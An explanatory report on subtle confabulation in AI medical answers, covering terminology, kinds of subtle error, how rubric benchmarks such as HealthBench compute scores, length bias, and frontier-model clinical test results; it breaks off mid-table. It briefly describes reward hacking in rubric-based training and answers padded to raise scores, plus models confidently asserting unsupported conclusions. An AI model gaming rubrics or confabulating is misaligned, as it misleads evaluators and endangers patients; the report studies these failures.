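# Subtle confabulation in AI medical answers and why rubric scores miss it

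## What separates an overt hallucination from a subtle confabulation in a medical answer?

Large language models learn from very large bodies of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text they receive. Assistants built on them answer patients' questions about symptoms, draft treatment plans and condense long clinical notes. Much of what they write is sound medicine, but some of it is false. The same process produces the true sentences and the false ones, so both sound equally confident. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. According to the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026), 91.8% of the physicians surveyed for *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) said they had encountered hallucinations.

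A model's treatment plan for a person with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain, could contain several kinds of error. *Hallucination* is the umbrella term for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a report of a normal brain scan that nobody performed. An *overt hallucination* is a fabrication that a reader can recognise or a simple lookup can expose. The plan might prescribe "Penmerol", a non-existent drug that Kim, Jeong and colleagues use as an illustration. A *subtle confabulation* is a false or unsupported statement or inference that fits the case and the prose so well that nothing in the answer signals it, such as advice to start antiretroviral drugs at once. An *omission* is the absence of a fact, warning or step that a sound answer needed. For example, the plan might not mention draining cerebrospinal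 fluid to lower the pressure inside the skull.

The advice on antiretroviral drugs comes from a real case. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on infectious-disease consultation, describes asking GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, for a management plan for such a patient. The model returned a detailed, structured list that a non-specialist could mistake for good work. But the plan advised starting antiretroviral treatment immediately, and a randomised trial had shown that more of these patients die when treatment starts immediately than when doctors defer it. The plan also proposed controlling the raised pressure medically, whereas guidelines call for removing fluid.

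Omissions do not count as hallucinations because they contain no statement that could be false. Bernecker (2017) makes a similar distinction for human memory in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*. He divides memory errors into omissions (failures to recall) and commissions (false memories), and classifies confabulation as a commission.

Evaluators often score medical answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written in advance. Each criterion adds or subtracts points when an answer meets it. The *grader* decides which criteria the answer meets, and may be a physician or another language model.

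### How a word from neurology reached language models

*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research, traces the term "confabulation" to Korsakoff's descriptions of people with amnesia. In 1901 Bonhoeffer separated spontaneous, dream-like confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which fill a gap in memory with displaced pieces of real memories. Berlyne later contrasted "fantastic" confabulations with "momentary" ones, which arise under questioning, and Kopelman then distinguished spontaneous from provoked confabulations. Confabulation is usually defined as generating false memories without intending to deceive. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* repeats this definition and adds that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction.

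Bizarre confabulations are famous but rare. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) cites studies in which implausible or fantastic confabulations made up less than 5% of the total. The rest were ordinary, mostly habits and repeated events that the patient mistook for one particular event. When a doctor asked one patient, CA, how her illness began, she described a sore throat so bad that she could not go to school, and said that her mother had called the doctor. The account seems normal until one learns that CA was 67 and had Korsakoff's syndrome. Another patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG needed a scan too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In both cases the story was plausible,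 so the listener needed the patient's history to recognize it as false.

*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a philosophical paper, argues against early definitions that required a confabulation to be false, since the same faulty process can produce a true representation as easily as a false one. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, similarly holds that a speaker confabulates when they lack the relevant evidence and do not realise it, so a confabulated claim may be true by accident. Bernecker objects that poor grounding is not enough to identify a confabulation, and looks instead at whether the apparent memory depends in the proper way on any past experience. This dispute is why the definition of subtle confabulation above includes the words "or unsupported". A model that reports a patient's potassium as normal without having seen a result has made an error even if the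 result later comes back normal.

When chatbots became popular, several medical authors proposed replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", a term from neurology. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They thought confabulation, a mistaken reconstruction from existing knowledge and context, was a closer description. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, added that the word is more considerate of people with mental illness and doesn't suggest malice. The American standards agency NIST adopted it as the name of a risk category in its 2024 guidance on generative AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, 2024).

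Smith and colleagues concede that fewer people understand "confabulation" and that it is less evocative than "hallucination". A deeper worry is that the word still describes a program as though it had a mind and a memory with gaps. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), who work in psychiatry, prefer "confabulation" for text errors but limit the comparison with human confabulation to observable behaviour. A language model has no episodic memory and no executive control that could fail. They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which has a signal to misread and can insert words that nobody spoke.

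That restraint seems right. Smith and colleagues go further and liken language models to a left brain hemisphere working without its right, which is suggestive at best. The analogy is safe when limited to the listener, who hears a coherent account, given with no intent to deceive, and can't tell from the account alone whether it is true.

### One word, several incompatible meanings

Those who agree on the word "confabulation" still disagree about what it means. In the loosest usage, it is a synonym for "hallucination". Kim, Jeong and colleagues write of "hallucination or confabulation" as a single phenomenon, and NIST's guidance does much the same.

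Research on uncertainty uses "confabulation" in a narrower sense. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked repeatedly for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes names KRAS G12D. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, still use the word this way. De Boer and colleagues similarly exclude errors repeated from training data, describing a model that makes them as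 "simply misinformed".

In October 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gave the word nearly the reverse meaning, although Yarin Gal also co-wrote the earlier paper. It calls a confident error a confabulation when no rewording of the question, change of instruction or change of sampling settings produces the right answer. If any of these changes does, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a riddle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", though they know the ark was Noah's. By that test the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes gets it right. The two senses overlap, for example, when a model gives a different wrong answer each time and never the right one.

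The remaining sense depends on how easily a reader can spot the error. In *ReFACT*, a set of altered science answers for testing error detection, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) define scientific confabulation as fluent, plausible text that is factually wrong and often takes an expert to catch. They contrast it with obvious errors that anyone can verify. One of their examples replaces "DNA" with "RNA" in an otherwise sound explanation of how cells copy their genetic material.

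The differences matter as soon as someone counts. The table applies each sense to three invented errors.

| Sense of "confabulation" | A wrong dose under every phrasing, on every attempt | A wrong dose on some attempts, the right one on others | A non-existent drug that a lookup exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for hallucination (Kim, Jeong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong and arbitrary (Farquhar and colleagues) | No | Yes | Only if the answer varies between attempts |
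| Wrong under every rewording (Kim, Gal and colleagues) | Yes | No | Only if no rewording yields a right answer |
| Plausible, and hard for a non-expert to catch (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers are hardly more consistent in how they use the umbrella term "hallucination". Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers about text models, all with "hallucination" in the title and published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 35% of the papers, the word meant a confident or plausible error, and they place MedHallu, a medical benchmark, in this group. In 40%, it meant any factual error, however hesitantly the model stated it. In another 21%, it meant output unfaithful to a supplied document, and in 4%, output that contradicts itself. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the clinical note would count as a hallucination under the "unfaithful" definition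 but not as an error under the first two.

The audit also checked whether papers separate hallucination from uncertainty by treating a confident falsehood differently from an answer such as "I don't know". The figure, 23%, is rough because it includes papers that acknowledge the difference without acting on it and leaves out papers that define hallucination as unfaithfulness, whatever they do about uncertainty.

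Kim, Gal and colleagues then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, who answered before seeing the proposed taxonomy. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. When asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has, and three quarters chose whether the error arises during training or generation. Few chose the type of task. Twenty-four volunteers are a small sample, and the audit covers machine-learning conferences, not clinical journals. But Heydari and Alavi reviewed 21 sources on healthcare and medical education and also found no consensus on the term or its definition. They warn that this makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are.

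From here on, this report uses "confabulation" in a sense close to that of Wang and colleagues, but includes unsupported claims as well as false ones. The model must state the claim with confidence, so a model that says it does not know has not confabulated. The definition does not depend on whether the model would repeat the error. Repetition matters for finding the cause and designing a detector, so the surveyed authors had good reason to consider it, but a doctor sees only one of the answers the model might have given.

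### Where the line falls

Because this definition depends on what a reader can notice, the difference between overt and subtle is a matter of degree and varies with the reader. Kim, Jeong and colleagues note that specialists are more likely to catch subtle inaccuracies in terminology or reasoning, which laypeople may struggle to notice. A patient might not question "Penmerol" as a pharmacist would, though a quick search would settle it.

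Whether an error can be looked up doesn't cleanly separate the cases either, since a wrong dose can be looked up too. But a strange drug name gives readers a reason to search, and the search shows whether the drug exists. An ordinary-looking dose gives them no such reason, so a reader who wanted to be safe would have to check every number in the answer. References vary in the same way. Heydari and Alavi describe fabricated citations with accurate-looking bibliographic details, and citations to real sources that have no bearing on the claim. A database search exposes the fabricated citations, but someone has to read the paper to find out that a real one is irrelevant.

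*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation, based on human writers, for why the wording of a subtle confabulation reveals so little. Its protocol, borrowed from the clinic, asks people to answer questions whose answers they do not know. One invented answer, about the contribution rules for a type of American retirement account, includes a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory withdrawals from age 65. Neither rule exists, but every term in the answer belongs to financial regulation. Software that compares texts usually turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar vocabulary near one another. Because the false and true answers draw on the same words, the distance ‖φ(false answer) − φ(true answer)‖, where φ is the conversion to an embedding, is small, and a detector that looks for displacement has little to find. A dosing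 schedule can be wrong in the same way, with one number changed and every other word intact.

### Kinds of subtle error

Kim, Jeong and colleagues group medical hallucinations by cause and manifestation into five clusters: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. Someone marking an answer will find it more useful to sort errors by what a checker must consult. This gives four kinds of subtle error: a wrong detail, an invented patient fact, an unsupported inference, and a false justification for a correct conclusion.

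A wrong detail is an incorrect dose, threshold, interval or similar particular in advice that is otherwise of the right type. The meningitis plan, for example, rightly included antiretroviral treatment for a patient with HIV, but at the wrong time. A reader can catch such a mistake with a guideline or drug reference, but only if they think to check that detail.

Checking guidelines won't expose an invented patient fact, because the claim is about one person. Kim, Jeong and colleagues had physicians annotate model answers about published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one of the errors they illustrate, the answer wrongly lists an "irregular pulse" among the emergency department's findings. An irregular pulse is an ordinary finding, so, as with CA's sore throat, only the patient's record shows that it is wrong.

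Readers can disagree about whether some details are invented. In another example from Kim, Jeong and colleagues, a clinical note records that a woman with chest pain denied edema, which is swelling from trapped fluid anywhere in the body, but the model's summary specifies *leg* swelling. The researchers count this as a hallucinated symptom, though a reader could fairly call it a loose paraphrase. Either way, finding it requires comparing the summary with the note phrase by phrase.

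An unsupported inference starts from true facts and draws a conclusion they don't support. In one case, a 37-year-old man with a rash had blood globulins of 4.7 g/dL, above a reference range of 1.9 to 4.1. The model explained the result as a sign of increased immunoglobulin production. According to Kim, Jeong and colleagues, the real cause was HIV, which had broadly activated the patient's B cells. Activated B cells do make immunoglobulins, but the model presented a textbook explanation as an interpretation of this patient's result, and a doctor who accepted it might have stopped looking for the cause. Catching this error takes clinical judgment, because the number is right and the general statement is defensible. This kind of error may also be the most common. Heydari and Alavi report that Kim, Jeong and colleagues attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than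 gaps in knowledge.

A false justification for a correct conclusion is the easiest confabulation to miss, because the part of the answer that most people check is right. In another case from Kim, Jeong and colleagues, the model recommended tetracycline for a woman with suspected Lyme disease who was 28 weeks pregnant. They give amoxicillin as the safe and effective choice. If a model had recommended amoxicillin *because the patient is allergic to tetracyclines*, the prescription would have been correct and matched any answer key, but the allergy would have been invented, since the case mentions none.

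A correct final answer doesn't rule out subtle confabulation, because the reasons given for a true conclusion can still be false. "She is pregnant, so give amoxicillin" and "she is allergic, so give amoxicillin" end in the same prescription. Checking only the prescription leaves the reasons unchecked, and each reason is a separate claim that could be false.

People do something similar. In the experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Bortolotti discusses, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they mentioned softness or colour, never position. Bortolotti notes that such a reply can be an explanation (a claim about what caused the choice) or a justification (a claim about what makes the choice a good one). The distinction is useful for medical answers. What matters here is whether the patient has an allergy, rather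 than whether the model's stated reasons match the computation that produced its conclusion, which is a hard question about the model's internals.

The invented reason can also outlast the correct advice. According to Bortolotti, the main harm of confabulated explanations is that they lead people to adopt further ill-founded beliefs. She describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage, who said he had been married for four months when it had been thirty years. Asked how he then had four children, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue. Similarly, once an invented allergy is in a patient's notes, the next doctor may withhold a drug that the patient could safely have taken.

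## How does a rubric turn a medical answer into a score?

Two good replies to the same patient may have hardly a sentence in common, so they can't be marked against an answer key the way multiple-choice questions can. Evaluators can instead ask a language model to give each reply one overall mark. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, compared such marks with physicians' scores on 50 cases and found a correlation of only 0.26. The correlation was 0.54 when the grading model used a rubric. A rubric replaces one large judgement with many small ones, and most of the medical thinking goes into writing it, before any answer exists.

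### From criteria to a number

Rubric writing usually starts with clinicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a process in which physicians review example answers from models, describe ideal behaviour and identify how answers fail. Each resulting criterion has a statement and a point value, and a grader marks it as met or not met, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A positive criterion describes something a good answer contains, while a negative one describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points.

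The wording of a criterion affects which errors it catches. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives rules to a model that drafts rubrics from patient records. Every criterion must be answerable with yes or no and include the actual value, such as "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" rather than "mentions the creatinine value". An answer that reported 9.0 would pass the second version. For safety-critical decisions, one criterion must check that the answer does not make a dangerous recommendation.

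The point values are harder to defend. *GAPS* (2025) argues that the people who wrote HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, gave no transparent rationale for weighting some criteria above others. *GAPS* presents a rival benchmark, with criteria drawn from guidelines, so its criticism is not disinterested. Still, the weights determine how many points an answer loses for a dangerous error.

The grader then takes the criteria one at a time. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, for example, send each criterion to the grading model as a separate request. Yan and colleagues write the final calculation as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

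score = clip( Σ wⱼmⱼ ÷ Σ max(wⱼ, 0), 0, 1 )

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and mⱼ is 1 if the grader marks it met and 0 if not. The top of the fraction adds up the points of every criterion met, including the negative ones. The bottom adds up only the positive points, which is the most an answer could earn. If penalties push the result below zero, "clip" raises it to zero. HealthBench uses the same ratio, and its overall score is the average over all its questions, usually multiplied by 100.

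A score of 60 therefore means that an answer collected 60% of the available points, after deductions, not that 60% of its statements are true. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, physicians wrote answers to 285 cases and other physicians marked them. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The physicians scored low because they left out things that the rubric authors wanted, not because two thirds of what they wrote was false. A missing fact loses much the same credit whether the writer forgot it or thought it unnecessary.

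### Specific and generic criteria

Farrow and colleagues illustrate the two main types of criterion with a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes. A question-specific criterion checks whether the answer identifies an autoimmune attack on the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas. A generic criterion, which would fit almost any question, checks whether the answer is factually correct. A grader can apply the first just by comparing it with the answer, but has to know what causes type 1 diabetes to apply the second.

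HealthBench combines the two. It has 34 "consensus" criteria, written in advance, and each was attached to a question when at least two in three clinicians agreed that it was relevant. Farrow and colleagues count these shared criteria as 14% of the benchmark's criteria. Physicians wrote the other 86% for individual questions. These question-specific criteria give the grader more information, but each covers only the fact its author expected to come up.

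### Three benchmarks

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, mostly of the kind a patient might have. According to Farrow and colleagues, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it, across 26 specialties and 49 languages. Questions have an average of 11.45 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and the standard grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI also reports two variants, HealthBench Hard ("Challenging health conversations") and HealthBench Consensus ("Validated by 2+ physicians").

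HealthBench Professional covers work that clinicians bring to a chatbot: reasoning through a diagnosis or treatment, writing documents, and finding evidence. It has 525 tasks from 190 physicians. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the benchmark in a larger collection, describes each task as writing the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. OpenAI grades these replies with GPT-5.4. Farrow and colleagues report a mean of 2.16 criteria per question. With two positive criteria of equal weight and no penalties, an answer can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, however many claims it makes.

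LiveMedBench takes its cases from online medical communities in English and Chinese, where verified physicians have replied to the original post. The published version has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria, a mean of 6.06 per case. The benchmark keeps growing, and the April 2026 version that Farrow and colleagues used has 5,286 cases. A small language model writes the rubric. It first assigns the case a theme, then extracts the relevant facts from the physician's reply and turns them into positive and negative criteria. GPT-4.1 does the grading. Two physicians checked 292 of the criteria, and one approved 96% of them and the other 91%.

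The theme also limits which errors the rubric can detect. Yan and colleagues explain that if the theme is emergency referral, the model discards long-term dietary advice. An answer to that case could then include a false statement about diet that no criterion covers.

### A paracetamol answer with a hundredfold error

In an invented example, an adult with a tension headache asks a chatbot what to take and gets two answers that are identical except for one number. The sound answer recommends a single 500 mg dose of paracetamol, and the faulty one recommends 50,000 mg. Most subtle confabulations are far less extreme, but if no criterion covers an error, its size doesn't affect the score.

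| Criterion | Points | Sound answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol or another simple painkiller | +5 | Met | Met |
| Warns against adding other products that contain paracetamol | +5 | Met | Met |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +6 | Met | Met |
| Asks about liver disease or heavy drinking | +4 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends an opioid | −6 | Not met | Not met |

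Both answers earn 16 of the 20 positive points and score 0.80. The rubric is reasonable, and even includes a warning about taking too much paracetamol by accident, but no criterion covers the dose. Adding a sixth criterion changes the scores as follows.

| Sixth criterion | Points | Sound answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16/20 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| "Is medically accurate", which the grader passes for both | +5 | 21/25 = 0.84 | 21/25 = 0.84 |
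| "Gives a single dose of 500 to 1,000 mg" | +5 | 21/25 = 0.84 | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| "Recommends a single dose above 1,000 mg" | −10 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

How well the generic criterion works depends on the grader's own knowledge and attention. Here the grader overlooks the extra zeros and gives the faulty answer five points for accuracy, which raises its score from 0.80 to 0.84. A more careful grader would have withheld those points, leaving a score of 0.64, the same as with the specific positive criterion.

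The last row is a hallucination penalty, a criterion that subtracts points for a particular false statement. Yan and colleagues give the example of suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. Such a penalty applies only if its author foresaw the error and worded the criterion broadly enough to cover it, and the grader recognises the match. The opioid penalty in the first table doesn't apply, because the answer is dangerous for a different reason. Farrow and colleagues planted clinical errors in real benchmark answers and found that the score often stayed the same.

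Even when a penalty is applied, points earned elsewhere can offset it. Suppose a third answer consists of one sentence: "Take one 500 mg tablet of paracetamol." It is safe, but it meets only the first criterion and scores 5/20, or 0.25. The faulty answer, after losing the maximum ten points for an enormous overdose, still scores 0.30. If it also included a question about liver disease, it would score 0.50, twice as much as the safe answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call for safety caps that points earned elsewhere cannot offset.

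Two features of this example make the error lower the score more. First, the penalty is ten points, while the average in the 500 HealthBench questions that Farrow and colleagues sampled is seven. A seven-point penalty would leave the faulty answer at 0.45. Second, the rubric has only 20 positive points. With 60, the same ten-point penalty would lower the score by 0.17 instead of 0.50.

Penalties can also be severe. Yan and colleagues report that their grader gave zero to answers with critical errors, such as missed contraindications, whereas a language model giving an overall mark did not. But scores can't fall below zero, and Farrow and colleagues excluded 64 of 585 LiveMedBench questions from their experiment because the original answers scored too low for a planted error to reduce the score further.

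### Why longer answers score higher

The one-sentence reply scored badly because it missed most of the points. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety and performance report on two ChatGPT models, gives as a reason for HealthBench's sensitivity to length. The extra text may be valuable, but a developer could also lengthen answers to raise scores without making them safer or more useful.

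*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested the effect directly by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length. Asking for detail changes what a model includes as well as how much it writes, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

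*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with median correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 across all six grading models. This is probably because longer answers to a given question usually cover more of the criteria; padding that covers no new criteria earns no points. Length alone did not raise scores across model families. One family wrote answers of about 230 characters and another wrote answers of about 520, but their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 respectively.

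*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates criteria that reward the presence of something from criteria that check for its absence. Across 4,000 answers from successive stages of a model's training, longer answers met more of the presence criteria, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting the absence criteria. Longer answers also contain more claims, each of which could be wrong. The results for length are correlations, but they are consistent with how rubrics award points. A longer answer can earn points for its extra true statements without losing any for its extra false ones, unless a criterion covers them.

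### OpenAI's length adjustment

OpenAI corrects for length by adjusting the score to s − c(ℓ − 2,000), where s is the ordinary score, ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters, and c is a constant for each benchmark. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. OpenAI estimated the constants by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity.

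The table gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. Each cell shows the adjusted score, followed in brackets by the unadjusted score and the mean length in characters.

| Benchmark | Points lost per extra 500 characters | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 51.4 (50.9; 1,922) | 53.3 (50.7; 1,567) | 55.0 (52.1; 1,514) |
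| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 22.9 (21.3; 1,794) | 28.7 (24.9; 1,523) | 31.4 (27.1; 1,450) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 94.7 (94.6; 1,919) | 94.8 (94.6; 1,553) | 95.5 (95.3; 1,511) |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 38.4 (40.7; 2,775) | 44.1 (46.8; 2,920) | 54.0 (56.6; 2,894) |

On HealthBench Professional, Sol's answers were 894 characters longer than the baseline, so the length adjustment lowered its score by 2.6 points. On the main HealthBench, the adjustment accounts for much of the reported progress. Sol leads GPT-5.5 Instant by 1.2 points before adjustment and 3.6 after. Luna scores slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Instant before adjustment, so its reported gain of 1.9 points comes entirely from writing shorter answers. Shorter answers may well be better for readers, but they aren't evidence of better medicine. Sol's large gain on HealthBench Professional, by contrast, hardly depends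 on the adjustment.

Differences in length can also reverse a ranking. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, against 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adjusting for length lowers KMed-31B's score by roughly 16 points and raises Sol's by about two, which moves KMed-31B from slightly ahead to well behind, at 25.25 against 41.21. The adjustment uses constants estimated from OpenAI's models, so its fairness depends on whether they suit a model from another developer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* makes a similar correction, applying a slope estimated from two models to all ten it tested, and cautions that this does not remove the influence of length.

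Developers also adapt to the length adjustment. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system in which several AI agents work together. Its designers told it to cut filler but never drug names, doses, score thresholds or warning signs, and its average answer on HealthBench Professional shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The shorter answers contain about as many clinical details that could be wrong. The adjustment depends on the number of characters, regardless of accuracy. In the paracetamol example, changing "500" to "50,000" adds three characters, and HealthBench's length penalty would deduct about 0.02 points out of 100 for them.

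## What do the strongest models still get wrong in answers that read well?

Leading language models can now lay out a treatment plan in exactly the format a clinician asks for. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested whether the medical content of such plans is as good as their presentation. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult cases about invented patients, each in their own specialty: a cardiac arrest during brain surgery, digoxin poisoning in a patient with heart failure, kidney injury with salicylate poisoning that resembled pneumonia, a ruptured aortic aneurysm at a hospital without vascular surgeons, and pre-eclampsia in a woman with asthma who was expecting twins.

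Each clinician also drafted an ideal answer, and the statements in it became the rubric. The five rubrics have 184 criteria in total, each worth one point (trivial) to five (critical), and none deducts points. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every case in a single reply, without web search or other tools, and clinicians decided which criteria each reply met.

On average, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the points, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The table shows the share of criteria met and omits two subject groups with fewer than five criteria each. The subject groups overlap because a criterion can have more than one label.

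| Criteria | Number | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction following | 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Safety | 67 | 38.8% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning | 123 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 42.3% |
| Worth 1 point (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Worth 3 points | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| Worth 4 points | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
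| Worth 5 points (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The models met most of the trivial criteria and a minority of the critical ones, which Ismail and colleagues call an inversion of clinical priority. "Inversion" is a slight overstatement, because the models met criteria worth three or four points about as rarely as the critical ones. The contrast is between ten trivial criteria and nearly all the others.

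The researchers' choice of cases also widened the gap. They kept a case only if the three models averaged less than 60% of its points. Critical criteria carry about 70% of all the points and trivial ones about 1%, so this rule favours cases where models miss critical criteria but hardly affects results on trivial ones. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model, but 33 of those 55 belong to the pre-eclampsia case. In the other four cases, the figure is 22 of 70. Ismail and colleagues treat the study as a pilot and say that five cases are too few to rank the models.

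The rubric detected every failure that the study reports, because the clinicians had written a criterion for each one, so the study is also not evidence that rubrics overlook such failures. Language models acting as graders could apply the criteria too, agreeing with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. The clinicians reconsidered any decision that at least two of the three graders disputed, which may have raised the agreement. The results do show that good presentation is a poor guide to the quality of the medical content. Ismail and colleagues expect that people comparing whole answers for overall quality would miss these failures, but they did not test this.

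### Two inferences that all three models missed

In the digoxin case, all three models kept to the admission diagnosis of heart failure and did not use the decisive clue, a falling BNP level, as evidence against it. BNP is a hormone the heart releases when excess fluid stretches it, so doctors measure it to follow heart failure. The patient's BNP fell from 1,240 to 680 after admission. It should have stayed high if excess fluid were still the problem, so the fall was evidence that the fluid overload was improving and that the patient's overnight symptoms had another cause. That cause was digoxin, a heart drug that is poisonous at high levels.

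The mistake matters because the two explanations call for different treatment. A doctor who still blamed excess fluid might give more diuretic, which can lower the patient's potassium and make digoxin more toxic.

The kidney case needs a longer chain of reasoning. The patient was taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, the diuretic furosemide and the blood-pressure drug losartan. Doctors call this combination the "triple whammy" because of how the drugs act together:

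1. The kidney filters blood under pressure. Hormone-like substances called prostaglandins help to keep open the vessel that brings blood to each filter, and the painkiller blocks their production.
2. Another hormone, angiotensin, narrows the vessel that carries blood away from the filter, which keeps the pressure up. Losartan blocks this effect.
3. Furosemide removes fluid from the body, so there may be less blood flow to make up for the lost pressure. The kidneys begin to fail.
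4. The kidneys normally remove salicylate, the substance that was poisoning the patient. As they fail, its level rises and the poisoning lasts longer.

No model connected the list of drugs to the kidney injury, or the kidney injury to the poisoning. Both links are textbook pharmacology, so the models probably had the knowledge but failed to combine it.

Both failures begin as omissions, but the first can easily become a subtle confabulation. An answer that leaves out the BNP trend and then says that excess fluid is causing the new symptoms has made an unsupported inference. It loses the points for the missing step but nothing more for the false conclusion, because the rubric has no penalties.

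A third failure is harder to judge. Labetalol is a standard treatment for the high blood pressure of pre-eclampsia, but it can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. The rubric required the models to call asthma a *relative* contraindication, meaning a reason to weigh the risk against the benefit. All three treated the drug as contraindicated without qualification, which rules out a first-line drug regardless of how severe the asthma is. For the asthma itself, this mistake errs on the side of caution. Ismail and colleagues support their criterion with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received intravenous labetalol while in hospital to give birth. The study shows that doctors use the drug in these patients, but not that it was the right choice in each case.

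In the aneurysm case, the models' answers did not clearly advise against attempting resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped pumping during the transfer to another hospital. Patients in that situation almost never survive. A model is unlikely to produce this advice by adding more things to do, because the advice is to withhold a treatment.

### Firm conclusions from incomplete records

The models in that study worked from a written case, but *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models tools for searching real patient records from one academic hospital. Clinicians wrote 25 questions like those a hospital asks when reviewing its own care, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers applied each question to 30 patients, making 750 cases. The models could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

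For each question, the clinicians also listed shortcuts the system must not take, such as treating the time when a doctor ordered a procedure as the time when it happened. A system that made this mistake in the CT question would count the 48 hours from the wrong moment, but it would still correctly answer "no" if the blood tests were normal throughout. Chatrath and colleagues therefore report both accuracy and "defect-free" accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the system took none of the prohibited shortcuts.

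They tested sixteen systems, each a model combined with software that lets it use the tools. The table gives results for five. Its fourth column covers only the cases where the right answer was "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Firm answer where none was justified | Claims supported by the cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
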